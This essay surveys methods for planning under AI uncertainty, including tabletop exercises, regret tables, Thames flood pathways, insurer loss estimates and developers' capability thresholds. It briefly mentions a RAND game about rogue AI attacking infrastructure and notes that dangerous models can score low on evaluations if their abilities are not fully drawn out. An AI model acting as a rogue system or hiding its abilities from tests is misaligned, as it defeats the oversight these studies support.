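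Users already make such judgements without numbers. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a given and kept only the three with a capability score of 3 or more, which gave a slowdown almost no weight. That choice looks more reasonable after the proofs of November 2026, but colleagues cannot tell whether the department put the chance of a slowdown at 2% or 20%. If it had written the figure down, they could have challenged it at the time, and in 2030 they could add it to the department's forecasting record.

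## Games and tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a guided session in which people play roles and make decisions in an invented crisis. Unlike officials testing a plan against a written scenario, the players have limited time, and other players may object to what they decide. A wargame also has an opponent who is trying to win. Prussian officers played wargames with maps, dice and an umpire in the 1820s, and designers of AI exercises still use much the same elements.

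### How an exercise runs

Suppose the agriculture ministry spends an afternoon rehearsing a crisis over the wheat bacterium with twelve people.

1. The organisers hand out roles, such as the agriculture minister, the head of the water agency, the company's chief executive and a spokesperson for organic growers. Each player also gets a page of private information. The chief executive's page mentions a river test that went badly and that the company never published.
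2. A facilitator describes the opening situation. It is May 2031, half the country's wheat depends on the bacterium, and dead fish have appeared in one river.
3. The players have forty minutes to argue, bargain and decide. The agriculture minister orders farmers in the valley to stop using the bacterium.
4. A referee rules on what happens next, using judgement, a table of odds or dice. Here, a third of the farmers ignore the order.
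5. The facilitator announces a new event, which organisers call an "inject": a newspaper has obtained the river test. The players then decide again.
6. After two or three turns, everyone drops their role and reviews the session, asking where they got stuck and what they lacked.

The referee strongly influences what people learn. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle so the Americans could not intercept them, and he sank sixteen of their ships in a surprise missile attack. The controllers refloated the fleet because thousands of troops were waiting to practise operations that needed the ships, and they later restricted what Van Riper could do. But the exercise was also supposed to test new ideas about warfare, and his attack had been the most informative test of them.

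Referees also have to improvise. In one game about an AI race, the player running Alphabet, Google's parent company, broke an American-led agreement by researching a forbidden technology and then openly admitted it. The referee, who had been surprised by the move, wrote afterwards that a real company would have kept the research secret and that dice should have decided whether it succeeded.

### What players can find out

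The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped to run crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. People who write checklists have this problem. A game partly gets round it by bringing in people with different aims. The chief executive in the ministry's game, for example, might withdraw the bacterium from sale a week before planting, leaving farmers with no fertiliser. The officials may never have considered that the company could be the one to stop.

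One session is rarely enough to bring out surprising moves. If a particular move has a 10% chance of appearing in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent sessions is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% for four sessions and 65% for ten.

Players more often discover missing powers and unclear responsibilities. The agriculture minister may learn that the licence gives no power over farmers who have already bought the bacterium, or that the ministry and the water agency each thought the other was testing the river. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an imagined flu pandemic that began in China. The draft report concluded that the laws putting the department in charge of the response were insufficient and often conflicted with one another. Covid-19 reached the United States a few months later, before officials had fixed many of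 these problems. An exercise does little good unless someone is responsible for solving each problem it uncovers by a set date.

Players cannot learn from an exercise how likely its crisis is, even by repeating it many times, because the designers chose the crisis. In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, held an exercise about a fictional monkeypox outbreak that started in May 2022. By coincidence, a real international outbreak of the disease, now called mpox, began that month. In the exercise, terrorists had released an engineered virus, and about 270 million people died. The real virus was natural and killed fewer than a thousand people in the first year.

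Role play may be better at predicting what people will decide once a conflict has begun. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green described six real disputes to participants, including one in which artists occupied a museum to demand government support. People who only read the descriptions and picked an outcome from a short list were right 28% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Game theorists were right 37% of the time. Groups that acted out the roles reached the real outcome in 64% of cases. It is unclear how far these results apply to a crisis that has no precedent, because the participants had a list that contained the right answer and the disputes had only a few parties with clear demands.

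### RAND's games about advanced AI

RAND, where the Delphi method began, runs what may be the busiest programme of AI crisis games. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Rich Girven, who helps lead the programme, counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. They added up to more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out at thirteen or fourteen players per session.

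In RAND's format for national security crises, the players act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players work out what the crisis means, discuss options prepared by their imaginary staff, and agree on a recommendation. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, explain that each scenario is meant to be both an emergency in itself and a step towards a future that AI has transformed.

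Prepared options let busy officials reach a decision in the two hours they can spare, but also steer them towards responses the designers had already thought of. Since all the players advise the same president, nobody plays China or an AI company and tries to block their plan.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, by Sytsma and three RAND colleagues (2026), reports on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The two scenarios were called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", and the players came from government, companies and civil society. In almost every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. The authors conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has to respond.

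Agreement across 26 games is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the designers built the games around an AI that severely disrupts the economy, which made players likely to worry about jobs. The players' knowledge of the tools governments would use to respond was more useful, and other people can check it. The fear that rapid job losses could overwhelm safety nets has a precedent. In spring 2020, Americans filed more than six million new unemployment claims in a single week, and many state offices fell far behind. But most people who lost their jobs that spring expected to return to them, so a government facing permanent losses would need to do more than process claims faster.

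Players in RAND's security scenarios also tended to ask for things that officials would have to prepare in advance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about a crisis involving rogue AI. The players' priorities were a way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. Experts could probably have identified the need for more resilient infrastructure without a game. The need for fast analysis is more specific, because players had trouble choosing a response when they could not tell what was attacking them.

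In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten sessions they ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic. By the calculation above, the organisers were about twice as likely to see a rare move in these ten sessions as in the four about rogue AI.

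RAND has also run tabletop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026). In each exercise, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members over two turns. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had backed FlowGPT, which makes for a better test than a foreign company's model would, because ministers who shut it down would be admitting a mistake and cutting off its legitimate users.

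Combining games with other kinds of evidence can strengthen their findings. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what companies and civil society groups could do about risks that governments are unlikely to manage in time. It draws on observations from five exercises, interviews with practitioners and a review of earlier research. If a player proposes that insurers refuse to cover unsafe AI, an interviewer can ask an insurer whether that is realistic.

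### A longer game about an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* simulates several years of competition to build advanced AI. Teams play the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, so one team's plans can conflict with another's. In 2024 its organisers reported on 43 games played over four years.

| | RAND's security games | *Intelligence Rising* |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Senior officials in one government | Rival states and AI developers |
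| Time covered | One crisis | Several years of a race |
| What players produce | Advice to the president | A history of deals, thefts and technical advances |
| Well suited to finding | Missing powers and plans | How rivals react to one another |

The organisers saw some patterns repeatedly. Teams negotiated international agreements but then struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a team that could not protect its work could lose its lead through theft. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete.

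That last pattern partly reflects the rules. The designers decided which technologies lead to which others and how dangerous it is to build powerful AI without enough work on safety. If they had made safety easier to achieve, more races would have ended well without a treaty. The difficulty of keeping agreements is more interesting, because the players created it themselves. Even so, people may break a promise in a game that they would keep in real life, where the other side will remember it for decades.

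The evidence also came from the experiences of the people who ran the games. They knew the games well, but they had helped design them, and a dramatic collapse is easier to remember than a dull negotiation. Readers could trust the pattern more if the organisers defined a broken agreement in advance and had an outsider count the cases from recordings.

### Rehearsals in companies and finance ministries

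*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios in which the public and politicians turn against them after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

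The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would try to shut down AI quickly and would find it difficult. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. The companies are therefore hurrying to educate members of Congress, to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the event. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

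Curi's account has much more about Congress than about how a company would stop an attack or help restore power. The companies may be rehearsing that too, but unlike RAND, they don't publish their findings. If an exercise showed, for example, that nobody on duty at a weekend had the authority to switch off a model, a regulator couldn't learn that from them.

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 16 October 2026 that the G7 countries would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The G7's group of cyber experts had already simulated a large cross-border cyberattack that May. AI can shorten the time between finding a software weakness and exploiting it, and a single incident can reach several banks because they share suppliers. The ministers had not set a date for the new exercises.

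A financial exercise can be more concrete than one about AGI because officials already know which supplier serves which banks and who is allowed to suspend a payment system. They can also call the emergency numbers during the exercise to check whether anyone answers.

### Does practice carry over to a real crisis?

Players in a two-hour game can order a national shutdown without the exhaustion or electoral risk of a real crisis. They are also seldom the people who would make the decision. In the European exercises, senior officials played their own ministers. This is still useful, because the same officials would draft the ministers' options in a crisis, but it gives little idea of how a frightened minister would choose between them.

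Designers' assumptions can end up in an exercise's findings. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a Canadian workshop in March 2025, where about thirty security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed possible futures without playing roles. Three of the five scenarios involved superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The organisers chose the scenarios to show neglected dangers, which makes sense for a workshop on security, and they present the report as a starting point. But participants who spend a day discussing superintelligence are likely to conclude that governments should think about it more.

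Designers can learn how much an assumption matters by changing it. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a similar weakness. Players who feared for their own system did not rush to strike first, but those confident in their cyber weapon made more aggressive plans. RAND could similarly run its economic scenario with jobs disappearing over two years in some games and ten in others.

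Few researchers have compared people who took part in an exercise with similar people who did not. Organisers more often hand out a questionnaire, and participants tend to say they feel better prepared after an interesting exercise. Medicine offers a better model. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating theatre teams through 106 simulated emergencies, some with a crisis checklist and some without. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklist and 23% without it.

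That comparison was possible because doctors broadly agree on what a team should do when a patient's heart stops. No such agreement exists for a rogue AI, but the G7 could still run a simpler test. Half of the officials could take part in an exercise while the other half spent the same time reading about the same risks. Six months later, everyone could face a different invented crisis, and judges unaware of which officials had practised could time how long each team took to find out who had the authority to act. This would show whether officials apply what they learned in one game to another, though a real crisis might still be different.

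### When the exercise becomes the evidence

Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, thinks these exercises can do harm. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), his response to the Axios story, argues that AI companies are repeating a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. In this script, serious people imagine a catastrophe and rehearse for it, journalists report the rehearsal, and readers worry because serious people are worried. The scenario then becomes evidence for its own premise, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Lawson compares such exercises to marketing, because a company can use them to tell Congress a story that favours the policies it wants.

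Lawson traces the name "day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. RAND gave the name to a method in the early 1990s. In a scenario from a RAND study published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

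The Iranian example is less damaging if thirty years of warnings led some companies and agencies to improve their defences, as they may have. But this reasoning could make any outcome support the warnings, since people could credit them when an attack fails and call them correct when one succeeds. Lawson accepts that planning for uncertain dangers is important and that some researchers are making wargames more rigorous.

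The organisers can reply with Girven's description of RAND's purpose: "The goal is not prediction but preparedness." A hospital that holds a fire drill isn't claiming that a fire is likely. This is a good answer when the results stay with the people who have to act on them, but it is less convincing when organisers publish the results as a warning or a company takes them to Congress. Preparation also costs money, so a government needs some idea of how likely different disasters are to choose which ones to prepare for.

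The organisers could find evidence of risk outside the game. Curi mentions a recent attack on South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The attack was much smaller than the catastrophe the companies are rehearsing for, but because it happened, it can support a claim about risk in a way that no exercise can. Organisers could also list which events they scripted and which the players caused, so that nobody mistakes the scripted events for findings.

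Organizers could run some games in which the alarm turns out to be false. In one version of the ministry's exercise, a sewage leak would kill the fish, but the players would not learn the cause until the last turn. Ministers who had banned the bacterium nationwide by then would learn about overreacting, which they could not do in a game where the worst always happens.

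## Stress tests, signposts and triggers for decisions

A minister who has read scenarios and taken part in a tabletop exercise still has to choose a policy. If advisers agree on how likely each scenario is, they can weight each policy's results by those probabilities and recommend the policy with the best average. If they disagree, they can start with a stress test, which checks how a policy would perform in each scenario. Most policies do well in some scenarios and badly in others, so advisers also need a way to compare policies.

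### Choosing the smallest regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by their regret, which is the best payoff available in a given future minus the payoff of the option chosen. The decision-maker works out each option's regret in every future and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, without having to assign probabilities to the futures.

Suppose a government is choosing between three ways to regulate advanced AI. Light rules would only require companies to report accidents, while licensing would require them to get approval before releasing a model. The third option starts with light rules and switches to licensing if a measure of AI ability passes a set value. The payoffs below are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

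| | AI progress slows | Progress continues | AI takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light rules** | 10 (0) | 6 (0) | −20 (22) | 22 |
| **Licensing** | 4 (6) | 5 (1) | 2 (0) | 6 |
| **Light rules with a trigger for licensing** | 8 (2) | 6 (0) | −2 (4) | 4 |

The trigger is the best option overall, although it ranks first only if progress continues, when it ties with light rules. If progress slows, the government has paid for monitoring and a licensing office it never uses. If progress accelerates sharply, companies release some dangerous models before licensing begins.

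This result depends on the trigger working in time. If it fires late and the take-off payoff drops below −4, the trigger policy's largest regret rises above 6 and licensing becomes the better choice. A minister who cared only about avoiding the worst payoff would choose licensing even if the trigger worked in time, because its payoff is never below 2. Savage's method is less cautious because it also counts the benefits a government gives up by being strict unnecessarily.

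### Objections to minimising regret

The method's choice depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a campaign group adds a temporary ban on advanced AI, with payoffs of −10 if progress slows, −5 if it continues and 12 if AI takes off. The ban's largest regret is 20, so nobody following the method would choose it. But the best payoff in a take-off is now 12 instead of 2, which raises the trigger's largest regret to 14 and licensing's to 10. Licensing now beats the trigger, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. Anyone who wants a particular result can look for an extra option that produces it, so advisers should check whether the same option still wins when they add or remove others.

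The list of futures matters just as much, because one extreme case can decide the result. Light rules have no regret and are clearly the best option if the take-off is left out. Adding it makes the method recommend the trigger, even if the chance of a take-off is one in a million.

Advisers can guard against this by working out which probabilities would change the answer. In this table, light rules have a better average payoff than the trigger if a slowdown is more than nine times as likely as a take-off. If everyone rules out a slowdown, licensing has a better average payoff than the trigger once the chance of a take-off exceeds 20%. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below such a threshold.

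The table also has only one payoff in each cell, which assumes that people agree on what counts as harm. A trade union and a software company would probably fill it in differently. The advisers could draw up a table for each and check whether any option has tolerable results in both, an approach similar to Stirling's plural advice. If none does, the minister faces a political choice that can't be settled by comparing payoffs.

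### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, developed a larger version of this approach called robust decision making. A robust policy performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. The analysis usually runs as follows:

1. Analysts and the people responsible for a decision agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
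2. A computer model calculates how a proposed plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those uncertainties.
3. Software searches for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The analysts change the plan to cope with those conditions and run the model again.
5. The decision-makers judge whether the remaining dangers are likely enough to justify paying for more protection.

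People consider probabilities only at the end, when they have a few specific conditions to discuss. For example, RAND researchers tested the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency east of Los Angeles, and found that it would do badly if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain reached the groundwater. The managers could then ask how plausible that combination was, which is much easier than agreeing on the probability of every possible climate.

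This method needs a model that can calculate the results. Water engineers have good ones, but nobody has a comparable model of how companies, workers and governments would respond to very capable AI. Running a poor model ten thousand times would mostly explore the assumptions built into it. For AI policy, it may be more honest to use a small table whose numbers people can dispute.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

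The trigger in the worked table lets the government put off a costly step until it has better evidence. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) describes a way to plan a series of such steps. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure stops being good enough. A flood wall might become inadequate once the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen in 2050 or 2090 depending on the scenario. They then draw something like a metro map, where each measure is a line that ends when the measure stops working, and stations mark where they can change lines. A cheap first measure may turn out to be a bad choice if it leads to a line with no connections.

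London has had a plan of this kind since 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains how the plan protects 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion from tidal floods. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has been in use since the early 1980s. Officials close it when a very high tide threatens to spill over the lower walls upstream. The plan sets how high the walls must eventually be, but the deadlines can change. Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of barrier closures, and every ten years it reviews the whole plan.

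At the first full review, officials moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The replacement still had to be working by 2070. According to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea had been rising about as fast as the original plan expected, which gave no reason to move that date. Officials decided to raise the upstream walls sooner because the barrier was closing more often, and higher walls would let them leave its gates open on more tides.

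In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials now expect to need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion (summarised in IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*). Greenwich Wire (2026) attributes this to heavier use of the gates than expected. This could make the plan's timetable unworkable, though it is not yet a formal change to the plan. The plan allows thirty years between choosing a replacement and having it in operation, so the choice would have to be made between 2020 and 2030. Even with the twenty years that the 2012 plan allowed, the deadline would fall between 2030 and 2040.

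The monitoring worked as intended, revealing the problem decades before the barrier was likely to fail. But London may still be short of time, since a new barrier takes so long to plan and build. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says that keeping seven options open until officials choose one requires rights to the land for all of them, in an area where land is in great demand.

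### Lead time, false alarms and the duty to act

A signpost is an indicator officials watch over time, and a trigger is the value at which a prepared action starts. The number of barrier closures on the Thames is a signpost. The agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Work to stay below the limit has to start years before closures reach it. Officials expect about 50 closures a year by 2035, according to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the Financial Times story. If they are right, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for the higher walls meant to relieve it.

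Lead time is a harder problem for AI because AI changes faster than sea level does. By an estimate that the Government Office for Science cited, the length of software tasks AI could complete grew 180-fold in the 23 months to February 2026, or about 58-fold in 18 months. Suppose a government needs 18 months to set up licensing and wants it in force before AI can handle tasks that take a person 160 hours (four working weeks). If the pace stays the same, the government has to start when AI can handle tasks of a little under three hours (160 ÷ 58). AI had already passed that point by February 2026, when it could complete 12-hour tasks.

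If the length of tasks instead doubled every six months, it would grow only eightfold in 18 months, and the government could wait until it reached 20 hours. So with a trigger, officials don't have to forecast a date, but they still have to forecast the speed of change during the lead time. They can rely less on that forecast by doing the slow work in advance. A government that had already passed the law and trained its inspectors might need only six months, and could wait until tasks reached about 41 hours even at the faster pace.

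Acting early also means more false alarms. Suppose officials check an indicator every three months, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over four years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If officials act only after two alarms in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance of acting by mistake falls to about 4%. But waiting for the second alarm delays action by three months, and at the recent pace the length of tasks would roughly double in that time.

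The Thames limit has the same trade-off. RIA Novosti reports more than 220 closures since the barrier opened, 50 of them in 2013–14. Using an average keeps one stormy winter from triggering a multibillion-pound project, but a lasting change also takes longer to show up.

The number of closures depends on how people operate the barrier as well as on the sea. The Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* (2023) says that the barrier closes more often than it would under its original operating procedures. The agency plans to stop using it for smaller river floods, which would reduce the number of closures but increase the flood risk in parts of west London. Officials who set a trigger should ask who can influence the measurement, especially if a company would be reporting on its own product.

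A trigger also needs someone with the duty, legal power and money to act on it. The Environment Agency owns only 12% of the Thames estuary's flood defences, so landowners and councils have to do much of the work. The *TE2100 Advisory Group letter to the Secretary of State* asked ministers to give the Thames Estuary 2100 plan legal force in spatial planning and find a long-term source of funding. Without these, a missed deadline may have no consequence until there is a flood.

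Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes automatic triggers. If certain AI abilities, kinds of accident or signs of misuse appear, a public body would have to tighten access, order an independent review or suspend the system. The proposal is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but Xavier gives no values for the triggers and nobody has tested it. Some AI developers have adopted capability-based triggers for their own models.

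A trigger that takes effect automatically makes delay harder, but it can also force an agency to act on a faulty measurement. A reasonable compromise would let a named official suspend the action for a few weeks at a time, but only if they publish a reason. This wouldn't guarantee a good decision, just as NASA's launch constraint didn't before the Challenger disaster, but outsiders could see who had made it.

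### How governments use AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science wants its 2026 scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for planning across the British government. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the office asks departments to test a plan against each scenario, find where it fails, and decide what to measure to tell which future is approaching. The office also asks them to look for actions that help in several scenarios and to separate those they can take now from those that depend on other people. In another exercise, called backcasting, a department starts from a future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

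Looking for actions that help in several scenarios is a sensible start, because officials can take them without first agreeing on which future is likely. Training staff to test AI systems, for example, would probably be useful in all five. It is harder to decide on actions such as licensing, which are very burdensome in one future but prevent serious harm in another. However, if every department uses the same five scenarios as a baseline, they may all miss the same possibility.

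Global Government Forum gives no example of a department that changed a policy because of the scenarios, though it was writing only weeks after they came out. The health department did choose which scenarios to use, but that changed only the test. The Thames plan is much better documented, with old deadlines, new deadlines and the reasons for the changes all public. A department could do something similar by publishing the plan it tested, the scenario in which the plan failed and what officials changed as a result. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the stress test improved the plan or was merely mentioned in it.

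### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

The least certain number in the regret table is the −20 for light rules in a take-off, because no take-off has happened. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, has proposed a way to estimate such losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls for the US government to describe hypothetical AI disasters and have insurers estimate what they would cost.

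Their model is a terrorism insurance exercise. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. The Treasury began an annual "data call" in 2016, and since 2017 all but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the coordinates and tells insurers to assume the cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer then estimates its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the total came to more than $240 billion.

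More than 90% of relevant insurers respond, and the terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. RAND's games seldom produce comparable estimates of loss. Insurers have the staff and software to make such estimates, and the government can compel them to take part.

The theory behind the proposal, set out in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), goes further than the terrorism exercise. One group would write scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process to learn from each other. In the simplest version of the model, the expected loss per year is the number of disasters per year multiplied by their average cost. If underwriters judged that a $240 billion disaster would happen once in 200 years on average,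 it would add $1.2 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who counted only past disasters would add nothing for one that had never happened.

*Dark Speculation* argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. That could happen if underwriters estimated probabilities, but in the terrorism exercise they estimate what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. A list of enormous losses without probabilities might well increase alarm. Separating the writers from the underwriters should help a little, since the writers will not be judging their own stories. But the paper also favours detailed stories with many causes, and such detail led Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters to overestimate probabilities. The underwriters could reduce this effect by estimating the chance of a broad class of events, such as any week-long failure of a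 large cloud provider, before they read the story.

FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that the terrorism programme was not designed for the particular features of cyber risk, and that most cyber incidents probably don't count as terrorism. It calls for a separate federal programme to share cyber losses. These points are a stronger objection to extending the government's financial guarantee than to copying the data call, which could cover accidents as easily as attacks.

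The shortage of data is a more serious problem. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack figures on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and proposes a federal database of AI incidents. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that many customers depend on the same few AI models, so one fault could cause losses for all of them at once. Carpenter et al. reply that an AI disaster would often do familiar kinds of damage. That is reasonable for a blackout or a cloud failure, whose losses insurers can estimate without knowing much about AI. It is less convincing for a disaster where people lose control of an AI system, since much of the harm might never become an insurance claim.

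Insurers' estimates could also be misleading if they covered only insured losses. As insurers excluded AI from more of their policies, the same disaster would appear to cost less each year, although the public would bear more of the losses. The Treasury could ask insurers to estimate total damage as well. Each year's exercise could include some small, fairly likely events, such as a one-day failure of a widely used AI model, so that the Treasury could compare the estimates with the actual losses when one occurred.

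## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Several AI developers have set triggers for their own models in published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and handling severe risks from those models. Most frameworks rest on an if-then commitment: if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. When Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, language models did little except chat. The company wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet but might appear quickly, as Anthropic (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*.

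A company makes an if-then commitment in four steps:

1. It foresees a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. It tests its models regularly, and early enough to leave time to react.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training it any further.

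People who disagree about the future can agree on such a commitment. An engineer who thinks no chatbot will ever help anyone make a weapon can accept a requirement for expensive safeguards at that threshold, expecting that the company will never have to pay for them. However, the company must recognise when a model has reached the threshold, and then spend money and time on safeguards even though its competitors may not.

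*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' frameworks, found conditions for halting development in eight of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven frameworks covered how the developer would draw out a model's full abilities during testing. If a developer neglects this, a dangerous model can score low and none of the promised safeguards will take effect.

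### Anthropic's biological threshold

Anthropic first grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the containment levels of biology laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe over the risk from people using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them once it knew more about such models.

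Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reached the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. The lower threshold required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic expected the higher one to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined.

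The 2025 wording is easier to test because a company can recruit science graduates and see how far they get with a model's help, whereas nobody can directly observe the risk of a catastrophe. People can still disagree about what "significantly" means.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tested a model thoroughly if it was well ahead of the last fully tested model. One sign of this was a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods), and another was six months' worth of other improvements. The 2023 version also called for tests to give a warning while dangerous capabilities were still a sixfold increase in effective compute away.

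Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In the October 2024 entry, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It had also finished a round of tests three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushing the tests and making them worse. That is a fair reason, but a longer interval also gives a fast-improving model more time to pass a threshold unnoticed.

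Under version 2.2, Anthropic would treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. A ministry might apply a similar precautionary default to the wheat bacterium. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Responsible Scaling Policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, and that ASL-3 had proved manageable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some governments had begun to require developers to publish them. Outsiders can check that other companies followed, but they have only Anthropic's account of how the policy affected its own engineers.

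### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear event that it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act, but that did not happen. Its models began to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

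A test can become almost useless once every new model passes it. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass a biology quiz, and that an evaluator initially puts the chance that a certain model is dangerous at 30%. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 4%, because dangerous models hardly ever fail. If it passes, the chance rises only to 32%. The quiz is therefore useful mainly for clearing weak models.

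Repetition reduces ordinary measurement error near a limit, but repeating the quiz would not help. Evaluators need a different test that more closely resembles the real danger. Anthropic supported a large "wet-lab" trial, in which people carry out laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that by the time they finish, the company has to make decisions about more powerful models than the one tested.

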